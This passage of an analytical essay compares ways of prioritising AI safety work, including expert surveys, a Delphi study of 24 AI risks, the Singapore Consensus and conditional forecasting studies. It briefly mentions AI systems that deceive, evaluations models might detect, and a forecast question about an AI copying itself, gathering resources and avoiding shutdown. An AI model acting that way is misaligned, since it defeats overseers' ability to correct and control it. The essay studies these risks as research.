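In a discussion under *What I Would Do If I Were Working On AI Governance* (johnswentworth, 2023), a LessWrong post, one commenter raised a more basic doubt, arguing that finding good intermediate goals is valuable work but "does not look like running a survey". In the commenter's view, it means starting from the desired end, such as not being killed by AI, and reasoning backwards to what would have to happen first. Researchers would attack one another's ideas, identify the main barriers and gather information about the options, to discover new goals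 and unexpected obstacles. A survey, by contrast, mostly collects opinions about goals that people already know. The commenter allowed that surveys can create common knowledge, meaning that people learn what others think and know that the others have learned it too.

A goal's average score in a survey doesn't include the reasoning behind it. Open questions can collect ideas that the ratings leave out. The 51 respondents to Schuett and colleagues proposed 50 further practices for AI companies, including protection for whistleblowers, which became one of the eight priorities in the survey by Uuk and colleagues. Some of the other proposals were only variations on practices already listed, and someone still has to examine each suggestion. But people also know things that a researcher working backwards from published arguments would miss. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with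 17 experts, held because many of the field's ideas exist only "in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations".

Räuker and Aird's questions could also support the kind of reasoning the LessWrong commenter wanted. A researcher could compare each respondent's theory of victory, a plan that starts from the desired end, with the goals that person would fund. This would show which goals people support under several different plans and which make sense under only one.

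Reasoning backwards has also been difficult. Muehlhauser wrote in 2021 that several people, including him, had tried for years to work out which goals were worth pursuing, with no obvious gain in clarity or consensus. Much of this work was private, and it usually failed to convince anyone who wasn't already sympathetic to its conclusions. Each chain of reasoning depends on many uncertain assumptions, and researchers had studied only a few of them in depth. A survey can identify which assumptions divide people, as the 2026 survey did with timelines and misaligned AI. Analysts can then see where a better argument might change what people fund.

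Rethink Priorities has since also commissioned an analysis, in which Michael Dickens reviewed 34 areas of AI safety and 77 organisations, looking for places where the next dollar or hire would most reduce the risk. The summit's organisers had asked the same question, which Dickens answered alone after looking up what the field was already doing. His conclusions depend on his own judgement, but he wrote down his reasons, so a reader who disagrees can find the step that seems wrong.

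## Delphi studies and consensus meetings

A Delphi study asks experts for scores and their reasons, shows each expert what the others answered and why, and then asks the same questions again. Most of the surveys described so far collected only scores.

Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer, who helped develop the Delphi method at the research organisation RAND, published an early trial in 1963. They asked seven experts how many atomic bombs a Soviet planner would need to cut American arms production by a stated amount. The first answers ran from 50 to 5,000. After five rounds, the largest was about twice the smallest. Nobody could check the final figure, so the trial showed that the rounds bring answers closer together but not whether they make them more accurate.

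### The procedure and its two aims

The organisers choose a panel, a list of items and a scale, and usually test the questions on a few people. In the first round, the experts answer alone and explain their ratings. The organisers remove the names and compile the answers and reasons. In the second round, each expert sees this material and can keep or change their earlier answers. The organisers can repeat this step until the answers settle or the planned number of rounds is complete. Because the answers are anonymous, nobody has to defer to a famous colleague, and anyone can change their mind without embarrassment.

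Saeri and colleagues, whose panel rated 24 risks from AI, wanted to remove disagreement caused by misunderstanding and expose any that remained. The panel's comments contain both kinds. In one case of misunderstanding, an expert asked for a new category for people denied a bank loan because of a biased AI system, since they don't use the system themselves. The list already had a suitable category, "affected stakeholder", so a reminder of its definition could have resolved this disagreement.

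The experts disagreed about how to divide responsibility between users and developers. One thought users should often bear more of it, because if the law blames knife makers for stabbings, they will end up making blunt knives. Another compared developers to social media platforms and thought developers were the best place to intervene. Saeri and colleagues think most disagreement about responsibility is about values, whereas better evidence could in principle resolve most disagreement about who is vulnerable.

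Some disputes combined disagreement about substance with different readings of a term. One expert couldn't see how infrastructure providers could be responsible for biased AI unless society gave up on privacy. Another held them highly responsible, partly because they supply data and control which models are available. The study's definition of infrastructure providers covered both data suppliers and computing suppliers, so the two experts may have had different companies in mind.

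### What 272 experts expected by 2030

The panel came from 37 countries. Members needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance. The 826 invitations that Saeri and colleagues could track brought in 163 participants, and the rest joined through a public sign-up form and professional networks. The rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three. Because experts judged severity only in their own fields, the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

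For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, three of which appear below.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations |
| 2. Minor | Serious injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
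| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | More than $100 billion | Global democratic collapse |

If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, experts were to use the highest level that applied, according to MIT FutureTech, the lab that led the study. A risk could therefore count as catastrophic by reaching that level on just one of the ten scales.

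The study's main ranking uses mean severity, the average of the severity levels weighted by their probabilities. In an example from MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, a risk with probabilities of 20%, 30%, 30%, 15% and 5% for levels 1 to 5 has a mean severity of 2.55.

Experts answered for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices but add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce them. These were the five most severe risks under business as usual:

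| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities: AI with abilities, such as deception or weapons design, that could cause mass harm | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics: a race that leads companies or states to release unsafe systems | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks: people using AI to develop or carry out attacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
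| Power centralization: AI concentrating power and wealth in a few hands | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information: AI unintentionally misleading people | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

Only 0.05 points separate first place from fifth, so the order of the top five means very little. Mean severity also gives limited weight to the worst outcomes, because each step up the scale adds only one point to the score, while most steps raise the financial threshold about a hundredfold. Competitive dynamics can therefore tie with dangerous capabilities even though its chance of catastrophe is about five percentage points lower.

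Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030. With pragmatic mitigations, all 24 stayed above 5%, and five were still at 10% or more. Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm were each at 12%, while power centralization was at 11%, as was inequality and unemployment.

### How to read the percentages

Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) opens with a one-in-five chance of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing harm "that could kill millions". The article later gives the full definition, which also includes a financial loss of $100 billion without any deaths.

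That threshold may be easier to reach than it sounds. One panel member thought it would be hard to keep the cost of discriminatory AI below $20 billion a year with practical measures, which adds up to $100 billion over five years. Saeri and colleagues asked how likely each level of harm was "to occur" over the period, so some experts may have added up many small losses while others imagined a single disaster. The researchers had already raised the threshold from $10 billion after a pilot, because some of the risks cause more damage than that every year.

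Another expert asked whether to count all harm that involves AI or only harm that would not have happened without it. The expert's example was a formula that overestimates kidney function in some groups of patients, who may then miss out on a transplant and die. If the realistic alternative is an expensive test that the same patients' insurance doesn't cover, some of those deaths would occur without the formula too. An expert who counts all the deaths will give a higher rating than one who subtracts those that would have happened anyway, even if both agree on the facts.

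Saeri and colleagues caution that the harms on each level may not be equally bad, and that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They treat 10% as a convenient reference point, and small changes to the scale could move a risk across it. The interval for false information already includes values on both sides of 10%.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* argues that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be "intolerable" under most established risk-management frameworks. That comparison is persuasive only if "catastrophe" means something similar in the frameworks and to the panel. A regulator could reasonably demand much stronger action against a 10% chance of a million deaths than against a 10% chance of losing $100 billion worldwide.

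The categories also overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Co-author Peter Slattery, quoted in Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, calls competitive dynamics "an instrumental risk that creates other risks", so a single disaster that began with a race could count under three categories. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the probabilities as if the risks were independent, because they never asked about the combined probability and the catastrophes are probably correlated. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%.

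The percentages are averages of personal beliefs, and the experts disagreed sharply about how likely a catastrophe was. They were specialists in AI risk rather than proven forecasters, and studies of long-range forecasting have found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. The figures therefore seem more useful for comparing risks than for estimating the odds of disaster.

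### Large risks and reducible risks

The two scenarios allow risks to be ranked both by size and by how much mitigations would reduce them. The table ranks the chance of catastrophe both ways, with rows ordered by the chance under business as usual. The share removed is the reduction in that chance divided by its business-as-usual value.

| Risk | Business as usual | With mitigations | Fall, in points | Share removed |
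|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 10 | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 9 | 43% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% | 7 | 39% |
| Misaligned AI | 17% | 9% | 8 | 47% |
| Environmental harm | 17% | 12% | 5 | 29% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 10 | 58% |
| False information | 12.8% | 7% | 6 | 45% |

Most of the figures come from Saeri and colleagues, but the 17% for environmental harm and the 7% for false information come from PPC Land, a trade news site. Those two may be unreliable, because the same article wrongly names fraud, instead of weapons and cyberattacks, as the panel's most common top concern.

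Competitive dynamics has the second-smallest original risk in the table but the largest share of that risk removed. Power centralization has the third-largest original risk and ranks sixth by share removed, and environmental harm comes last. Four of the shares lie between 43% and 47%, too close to rank because the figures are rounded.

The fall in points is more useful than the share for estimating how much risk the mitigations would remove. The fall equals the original risk multiplied by the share removed, much as importance and tractability multiply in the framework for choosing causes. Competitive dynamics ties with dangerous capabilities for the largest fall, even though its original risk is almost five points lower.

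None of these columns measures leverage, because the experts didn't estimate how much effort each reduction would take. Saeri and colleagues offer three possible reasons why the biggest risks tended to fall furthest: mitigations may work better on them, work on them may already be under way, or they may have had further to fall. Dividing by the original risk deals with much of the third possibility but can't separate the other two. The team described the mitigations only briefly, so experts may have imagined different policies. Because the description included the phrase "cost-effective", an expert might also assume that governments would do little to cut data centres' emissions if doing so is expensive, and the small fall would then reflect low effort.

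The large fall for competitive dynamics may also have occurred because the scenario assumes away part of the problem. Experts had to suppose that organisations and governments were making sensible efforts on AI risks, but a race is dangerous largely because it stops them from making such efforts. The result is therefore weak evidence that a funder could slow the race cheaply.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Priority Risk View* gives a similar ranking based on the fall in mean severity. That measure separates the risks less clearly, because every fall was between 0.36 and 0.53 points.

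### Agreement and accuracy

The best evidence on whether Delphi rounds improve accuracy comes from experiments in which researchers could check the answers. In a 1999 review, Gene Rowe and George Wright compared Delphi groups with simple averages of answers that people gave separately. The Delphi groups were more accurate in 12 studies, less accurate in two and tied in two. Against ordinary group discussion, they were more accurate in five comparisons, less accurate in one and tied in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi did better than other structured ways of consulting a group.

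This fairly good record may not carry over to AI risk. Many of the experiments asked students questions whose answers were known or soon would be, and gave them little more than the group's average as feedback. Someone who knows a country's population can move the group towards the truth. Nobody on a panel about AI in 2030 has that kind of knowledge, although some may have better arguments than others.

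Panels can also converge on something false. In a study published in 1971, Frederick Cyphert and Walter Gant told participants that their group had rated an item highly when the group had rated it below average. In the next round, participants rated the item well above average. Agreement after feedback is therefore weak evidence that a panel is right, unless its reasons also improved.

Saeri and colleagues don't report in their main text how far the ratings moved between rounds, so it is hard to judge what the second and third rounds added. Some comments show that experts read one another's reasons. One expert objected that colleagues were underestimating how often users deliberately provoke toxic content, and another was surprised that so few people saw a high risk of it in the arts and recreation. But the survey form may have discouraged changes, because it already contained each person's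 previous answers and leaving them alone took the least effort.

The feedback could also have influenced the panel. Experts saw AI-written summaries alongside histograms and individual comments. One third-round summary, about misaligned AI, reported that "skepticism dominates" about pragmatic mitigations. It accompanied 12 comments, although 125 experts had said they knew the subject. The sceptics may have been typical, or just more willing to write. A histogram of the ratings would have helped experts tell the difference, but those in a hurry might have read only the summary.

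The results also depend on how a panel defines consensus. For ratings of vulnerability and responsibility, Saeri and colleagues required at least 90% of answers to be within one point of the median and more than 60% to be exactly on it, although their supplement gives the second figure as 50%. Consensus was reached on 81% of the combinations of risk and group with a median of "extremely vulnerable", compared with 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable".

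The team concludes that experts agree most about the extremes, but this is partly a result of arithmetic. When the median on a five-point scale is 5, more than half of the answers must be 5s, so a 50% consensus threshold is always met and a 60% threshold is nearly met. A median of 3 doesn't guarantee that most answers are 3s. For severity, the team sensibly set no consensus threshold and published the distributions instead.

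More rounds can't fix a question that doesn't suit its subject. The panel also rated risks to the welfare of AI systems, but none of the ten kinds of harm covered harm to an AI. Experts were told to adapt the column on human rights, and several said their ratings reflected confusion about the question. Saeri and colleagues left this risk out of their figures and warned readers not to treat its low scores as a judgement that it is unimportant. The comments were more useful than the ratings here, because without them the survey might have produced a misleading result.

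### Agreement without a ranking

A consensus meeting also involves several rounds of comments, but it aims to produce a text that the participants can broadly accept. Singapore hosted one on AI safety research in April 2025 and another in May 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), published in July, updates the 2025 text using the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review backed by 29 governments, and other recent work on research priorities. The writers sent the draft to a 14-member steering committee and all attendees, and revised it several times after written and face-to-face comments. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed.

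The result groups about 35 priorities into seven policy areas. Priorities for cyberattacks include harder tests of AI's offensive abilities and faster ways to patch critical software. Those for loss of control include tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested. The description of the process mentions no vote, and the priorities have no scores or numerical order.

The 2026 text adds a fourth main research area, society's ability to withstand AI failures and misuse, to risk assessment, development and control. Casper and Mindermann explain that a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. A funder can infer from this that the subject has become more important, but not which other subjects should receive less money to pay for it.

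The meeting gains legitimacy from its contributors, who include researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei, as well as staff from public AI institutes in Britain, Japan and South Korea. In the Delphi study, 79% of the experts whose region was known came from Europe or North America, and only nine worked for leading AI companies. Officials in Beijing could easily dismiss a ranking from such a panel, but would find it harder to dismiss the meeting's text because researchers from Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Lab contributed to it, even though everyone took part in a personal capacity.

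The text also identifies research that rivals can share with little harm to themselves, such as methods for checking that companies and countries keep their commitments. Casper and Mindermann compare this to Boeing and Airbus cooperating on aviation safety. A ranking by average importance wouldn't show which projects rivals can share this way.

However, a funder who can afford five of the 35 priorities gets little help in choosing them. The text contains some clues. It describes the science of child safety as comparatively mature and says the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt common standards and safeguards that are hard to remove. Extra research money may therefore achieve less there than in a field that lacks basic methods. But the funder would have to find such remarks and weigh them without knowing how many contributors agreed with them.

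Seeking broad agreement can also exclude proposals that some participants consider vital and others harmful. An anonymous survey would at least record such a split. In a meeting, a junior researcher may hesitate to contradict a well-known member of the steering committee, a pressure that Delphi studies try to reduce.

Power centralization, inequality and unemployment, and environmental harm are three of the five risks that stayed above 10% with mitigations in the Delphi study, but none has its own policy area in the Singapore text. This probably reflects the meeting's remit, which covered only technical safety research, more than its participants' views. Both groups gave prominence to weapons and cyberattacks, but their agreement isn't independent confirmation, since at least ten people contributed to both projects.

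The organisers of a future meeting could recover much of the missing information by asking participants to divide 100 points anonymously among the agreed priorities, then publishing the spread of answers with the text. This would take only a few minutes, but it might reduce the meeting's legitimacy, because a government or company may be willing to endorse a list that includes its rivals' priorities but not a ranking that puts its own at the bottom.

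## Ranking questions by conditional forecasts

The surveys and panels described so far asked people how important, severe or deserving something was. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting and its use in decisions, instead asks for probabilities and derives importance from them. A forecaster gives the chance of an outcome U, such as AI causing human extinction, the chance of an earlier event c, and the chance of U if c happens. The researchers use these three numbers to calculate the information gain as a share of the maximum.

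This format makes it harder to call every question very important, because the numbers have to fit together. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 1% can't consistently say that an event with a 50% chance of happening would raise it to 5%, since a 50% chance of a 5% risk already implies an overall risk of at least 2.5%.

### Seventy-five questions from 24 interviews

McCaslin and colleagues tested the method between May 2022 and October 2023. In interviews of about an hour, they spoke to 21 experts on AI and on threats to humanity's survival, and to three superforecasters, generalists whose past forecasts had scored well for accuracy. Each person estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 (defined as a world population below 5,000), then looked for events that would change this estimate a lot. They had to consider each event at least 10% likely. Most people did this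 for three dates, starting with the nearest, which produced a chain of events called a conditional tree. The researchers offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the best questions.

Interviewees didn't have to word their ideas precisely. One expert feared a "warning shot" in which AI excludes many people from an important part of life and the response is inadequate. A separate team of question writers turned this into five possible events, any of which would count if it happened by 2030. In one, AI systems stop at least 5% of a democracy's voting-age citizens from voting in a national election. In another, they cut off at least 1% of a country's population from much of their money for a year. The final question doesn't quite match the expert's concern because the writers left out the inadequate response.

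The interviews produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters, who all thought extinction unlikely, spent about a minute judging each one. The team shortened the list using these answers and rankings by colleagues who knew the experts' views well. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each remaining question. Eleven experts answered three or six questions each, so only four to six of them judged any one question. The average estimate of extinction risk was 0.25% among the superforecasters and 16.8% among the experts.

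### How likelihood and size of update combine

One superforecaster put the risk of extinction at 0.1% and the chance of the lockout at 0.5%, but would raise the extinction risk to 10% if the lockout happened. Multiplying 0.5% by 10% gives 0.05%, so half of the forecaster's extinction risk came from futures with a lockout. Without one, the risk would drop to about 0.05%. Learning whether the lockout happened would reduce the entropy of the extinction forecast on average from 0.0114 bits to 0.0085, an information gain of 25% of the maximum.

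The table shows how the gain changes with the other two numbers when the starting risk stays at 0.1%.

| Chance of the event | Risk if it happens | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10% | 25% |
| 0.05% | 10% | 2.3% |
| 43% | 0.11% | 0.05% |

The first row shows the superforecaster's real answer. The second row is an invented case in which the event is a tenth as likely and the gain is about a tenth as large. The third row uses the group's average answers about a well-known bet on whether a computer will pass a demanding Turing test by 2030. The superforecasters thought a pass was quite likely, but it would hardly change their estimate of extinction risk.

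The other seven superforecasters thought the lockout much more likely, at 18% on average, but most would barely change their forecasts if it happened. Their average information gain was about 0.5%. The eighth person's answer raised the group's average to 3.55%, its second-highest for any question. The group's top-scoring question also ranked first because of one person's strong opinion.

McCaslin and colleagues defend the plain average by arguing that an outlier in a tiny sample may represent a real faction in a larger population. That is a fair reason to keep the lockout question on a list of candidates. But eight people are too few to tell whether the outlier represents a faction or is just one person with an unusual view. The same forecaster's snap judgement two months earlier had implied a gain of only 1.8%.

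### Comparison with popular questions

To test whether so much interviewing was worth the effort, the team gave the superforecasters ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold, two websites where the public makes forecasts, and compared these questions with 13 from the interviews. The table gives the average information gain for seven of the interview questions and, in the last row, for one of the website questions.

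| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the response barely reduces the danger | 6.34% | not asked |
| By 2030, AI locks many people out of voting, money, travel, housing or the internet | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| By 2050, developers try to disable an expensive AI system because it sought power | 1.59% | 3.00% |
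| By 2030, experts think small groups could eventually make a pathogen able to threaten extinction | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| By 2070, AI spending is huge, alignment looks hard and politicians pay little attention | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| By 2070, there is no aligned AGI | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| By 2040, a machine outscores graduate students in an exam set by experts | 0.14% | 4.19% |

Nine of the 13 interview questions were more informative than any of the ten popular ones. Among questions with answers due by 2030, the interview questions were, on average, nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = .025). For later dates they were eleven times as informative, but this difference wasn't statistically significant (p = .10).

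For 2030, the interview questions would still be about six times as informative without the unusual answer about the lockout. The later result is less robust, since dropping the question about a million deaths cuts the ratio to about five. The order of individual questions has even weaker support, because McCaslin and colleagues found no significant difference between any two questions' average scores after correcting for the number of comparisons.

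The comparison may also have favoured the interview questions, because the same eight superforecasters helped to choose the finalists and then judged them, whereas the popular questions qualified mainly by the number of people who had forecast on them. This overlap is unlikely to have helped the 2030 finalists, because the snap round did not reliably pick out questions that the superforecasters found informative. The correlation between the information gains implied by the one-minute and 20-minute answers was 0.03 for the 2030 questions. The question about deep-learning revenue scored zero with every superforecaster in the snap round but finished second among the 2030 questions.

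The head start was probably small, but only because the scores were so unstable. Some change is natural, since people had more time to think and the writers had reworded one of the questions. For the later dates the correlation was 0.99, but this probably reflects one person's very high score for the question about a million deaths, since the correlations for most of the other questions were between 0.1 and 0.4. Because the snap judgements were unstable, the team may also have discarded some of its best questions. A question about AI buying goods on its own, which the team kept at random from the bottom half of the list, came second among the experts' 2030 questions.

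McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that the popular questions had a different purpose. People on the forecasting websites answer questions they find interesting in themselves, and nobody there is rewarded for finding good indicators of extinction. The ninefold advantage was also found only among eight sceptical forecasters. The experts judged just two of the popular questions, and found one of them more informative than most of the interview questions they rated.

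### What the two groups wanted to know

Superforecasters got more information from questions about concrete harms, and experts got more from whether alignment had succeeded. The question about aligned AGI was the most informative for the experts but ranked seventh of 13 for the superforecasters. If no aligned AGI existed by 2070, the experts would on average raise their estimate of extinction risk by half, while the superforecasters would lower theirs by a fifth. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took the absence of aligned AGI as a sign that nobody had built AGI at all.

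To count as AGI in that question, a system must, among other things, average 90% on a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The largest version of GPT-3 scored 43.9%, but leading models have since passed 90%. The answer now depends mostly on the other conditions, which are that the system does well on alignment tests and that safety researchers are confident it isn't deceiving them. A forecaster answering the question today would be judging something rather different from what the experts judged in 2023.

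Questions about 2050 and 2070 gave the experts an average information gain of 5.9%, compared with 0.63% for questions about 2030. The difference was statistically significant (p = .043) and didn't depend on any single question or respondent. This is discouraging for anyone looking for early warning signs, because the people most worried about AI expected to learn little from the pre-2030 events they were asked about.

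McCaslin and colleagues tentatively suggest that governments may learn less about extinction risk than they assume from tracking AI's abilities and investment in AI. The experts' scores give this some support, but the superforecasters' scores give less because one of their highest-scoring questions was about revenue.

### Questions that bring two people closer

Two people can both find a question informative and disagree just as much after learning the answer. The institute therefore has a second measure, the value of discrimination, which is the expected fall in disagreement between two people:

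value of discrimination = disagreement now − [P\*(c) × disagreement if c happens + P\*(not c) × disagreement if c does not happen]

Here P\* is a compromise between the two people's estimates of how likely c is. (It is the geometric mean of their odds, converted back to a probability.)

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, illustrates this with Alice, who puts the risk of extinction at 1%, and Bob, who puts it at 40%. They agree that extinction is 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030, and less than 1% likely if it doesn't. But Alice gives such growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%, so the compromise estimate for growth is about 8%. Their extinction forecasts are now 39 points apart. The gap would be zero if the growth came, and 0.6 points if it didn't, with Alice at 0.1% and Bob at 0.7%. The expected gap is therefore 0.92 × 0.6, or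 a little under 0.6 points, so learning whether the growth happens would remove nearly all of their disagreement. The institute measures disagreement on a logarithmic scale, so that differences between small probabilities count, and on that scale the question removes 99.3% of it.

The value is negative when the answer is expected to increase the disagreement between two people. For example, one might take a new AI treaty as proof that governments had the problem under control, while the other might take it as proof that something had gone badly wrong.

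Rosenberg and colleagues tried to find questions like Alice and Bob's by working with real people. In April and May 2023 they brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people seriously concerned about AI. Over eight weeks the groups read background material, argued on a forum, met on video calls and practised summarising each other's views. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant spent 31. The two groups disagreed about the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity doesn't recover.

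The discussion barely narrowed the gap. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates gave the political response to AI that spring as the reason, so little of the change can be credited to the sceptics' arguments. An earlier tournament run by many of the same researchers had a similar result. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion, with rewards for sharing good arguments, had not materially changed either side's views.

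The participants and organisers proposed about 250 questions that might explain the disagreement, and the participants forecast the best 33. One of the strongest was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but would take a demonstration seriously, and the concerned group would be reassured if years went by without one. Learning the answer should shrink the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%.

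Other questions were useful to only one group. The sceptics' best questions included whether anyone would develop weapons capable of causing extinction and whether AI would heavily influence a democratic election. The concerned group's best questions included whether major powers would go to war with each other. Several popular topics were surprisingly uninformative for the median member of either group, including faster American economic growth and AI that writes academic articles or successful apps without help.

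Both groups would also learn a lot from seeing their own peers change their minds (superforecasters for the sceptics, respected alignment researchers for the concerned group). Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because such a change would signal surprising new evidence. If so, these questions are useful for prediction but make a poor research agenda, because a funder would still have to find out what the evidence was.

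### Why one question settled so little

Part of the explanation is that, by the rules of probability, a sceptic whose forecast starts at 0.1% can't expect more than a 10% chance of it ending up above 1%. The Forecasting Research Institute adds that when people disagree a lot, probably no single question would resolve much of the dispute, because otherwise they would already disagree less. Alice and Bob are an exception because their whole disagreement is about one event.

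The real participants disagreed mostly about what would happen after 2030, so a question that resolves in 2030 can do little to settle their disagreement. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humanity as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The groups were much closer on whether AI would cause extinction, a halving of the population or very low wellbeing at some point in the next thousand years, with a median of 40% among concerned participants and 30% among sceptics.

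Several questions together might do better than one, but their separate scores can't be added up because the events are probably correlated. Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask about combinations, but McCaslin and colleagues asked seven superforecasters about all 16 combinations of answers to four of the superforecasters' best questions. The group's estimate of extinction risk would rise to 10.7 times its starting value if all four bad events happened, and fall to 0.3 times that value if none did. This range is much wider than most single questions produced, though each person had to give 32 probabilities.

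Two of the seven people had also roughly quadrupled their estimates of extinction risk since the main survey, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues say that either events in the intervening months or thinking through the scenarios may explain the increases. If thinking through the scenarios was the cause, making conditional forecasts partly shapes the opinions they are meant to measure.

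### How far to trust the numbers

Forecasters found these tasks difficult. Many of the superforecasters' and experts' first answers put the risk from one route above the total risk, the incoherence described at the start of this section. The survey software flagged such answers and prompted people to revise them. This makes the numbers consistent, but it can't show which number was wrong. Someone told that 1%, 50% and 5% don't fit together can change any of the three, and the information gain depends heavily on which one they change.

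There is also little evidence that conditional forecasts are accurate, or that anyone can forecast decades ahead. Most research on skilled forecasters covers questions that resolve within two years. The superforecasters underestimated AI progress even over short periods. In the earlier tournament, they expected an AI to win its first gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a secondary source, reports that superforecasters had given only a 9.7% chance to a set of AI benchmark results that later occurred.

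These surprises don't refute the sceptics' estimates of extinction risk, because the sceptics said that progress in many AI abilities was a weak reason to change those estimates. But if they underestimated how soon AI would reach certain abilities, they probably also underestimated the probability of other events that depend on those abilities. Correcting those probabilities would change the ranking of questions.

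Most of the questions in both studies stay open until 2030 or later, so a direct test will have to wait. McCaslin and colleagues propose asking the participants again then, to see whether those who said an event would double their estimate actually double it. They have also posted several of the best questions on Metaculus and Manifold to collect forecasts from more people.

The other obstacle is the work involved. The experts were happy to be interviewed but much less keen to spend 20 minutes on each forecast. For future studies, McCaslin and colleagues recommend shorter interviews that each lead to one or two questions, with language models or paid volunteers helping to write and filter the questions. This would save a great deal of work but wouldn't solve the shortage of experts willing to make the forecasts that produce the ranking.

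### From warning signs to policies

When the Forecasting Research Institute published the interview study, a reader was surprised that experts thought extinction more than twice as likely with a lockout as without one. A lockout might suggest that AI is more dangerous than people had thought, but the reader noted that it could also frighten governments into acting. The institute replied that only a handful of experts had judged the question, and that they may have doubted that a lockout would provoke a useful response. It added that the concerned group in the other study, which included many of the same people, would lower its estimate of risk after a series of increasingly deadly AI accidents, mostly because the accidents could frighten governments into acting.

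Rosenberg and colleagues asked for the risk "conditional on" an event, and most participants took this to include everything the event would reveal about the world, so their answers don't show whether the event itself would do good or harm. One concerned participant would become less worried after a year of 15% economic growth. Such growth would probably mean very powerful AI already existed and humanity had survived the year, which is good news even if growth does nothing for safety.

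This matters most for policies. Whether governments would require testing of AI models before release was one of the questions that were surprisingly uninformative for both groups. Testing may still reduce risk, but governments may also be more likely to require it when AI is dangerous, and the two effects could cancel out. Suppose, as an invented example, that the risk of disaster without testing is 30% if AI is dangerous and 15% if it isn't, and that testing cuts either figure by a third. Governments require testing only after seeing signs of danger, so AI is dangerous in the futures with testing, and the risk there is 20%. AI is also dangerous in a third of the futures without testing, because governments miss the signs, so the average risk there is also 20%. A forecaster who learned that testing had become law would not change their estimate of the risk, even though the law prevents a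 third of the disasters wherever it applies.

To be useful, a forecast conditional on a policy has to hold the rest of the world fixed. One way to do this would be to ask forecasters to imagine that a testing law passes by a single vote, and then that it fails by a single vote. The state of AI would be nearly the same in both cases, so the difference in risk would mostly be the effect of the law.

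McCaslin and colleagues leave policy forecasts to a later stage. The institute has since assessed safeguards as well as risks in its research on AI-assisted biological and cyber attacks. Superforecasters and specialists have tended to agree more about these attacks than about extinction, so a ranking of safeguards against them may depend less on which group the organisers ask.

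## Asking experts how variables act on one another

A conditional forecast connects one event to one outcome, while structural analysis estimates how strongly each variable in a list acts on each of the others. The best-known version is MICMAC, a French acronym for "cross-impact matrix multiplication applied to classification". It dates from the 1970s, when Duperrin and Godet used it in *Méthode de hiérarchisation des éléments d'un système* to study the future of nuclear energy in France.

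### Filling in the matrix

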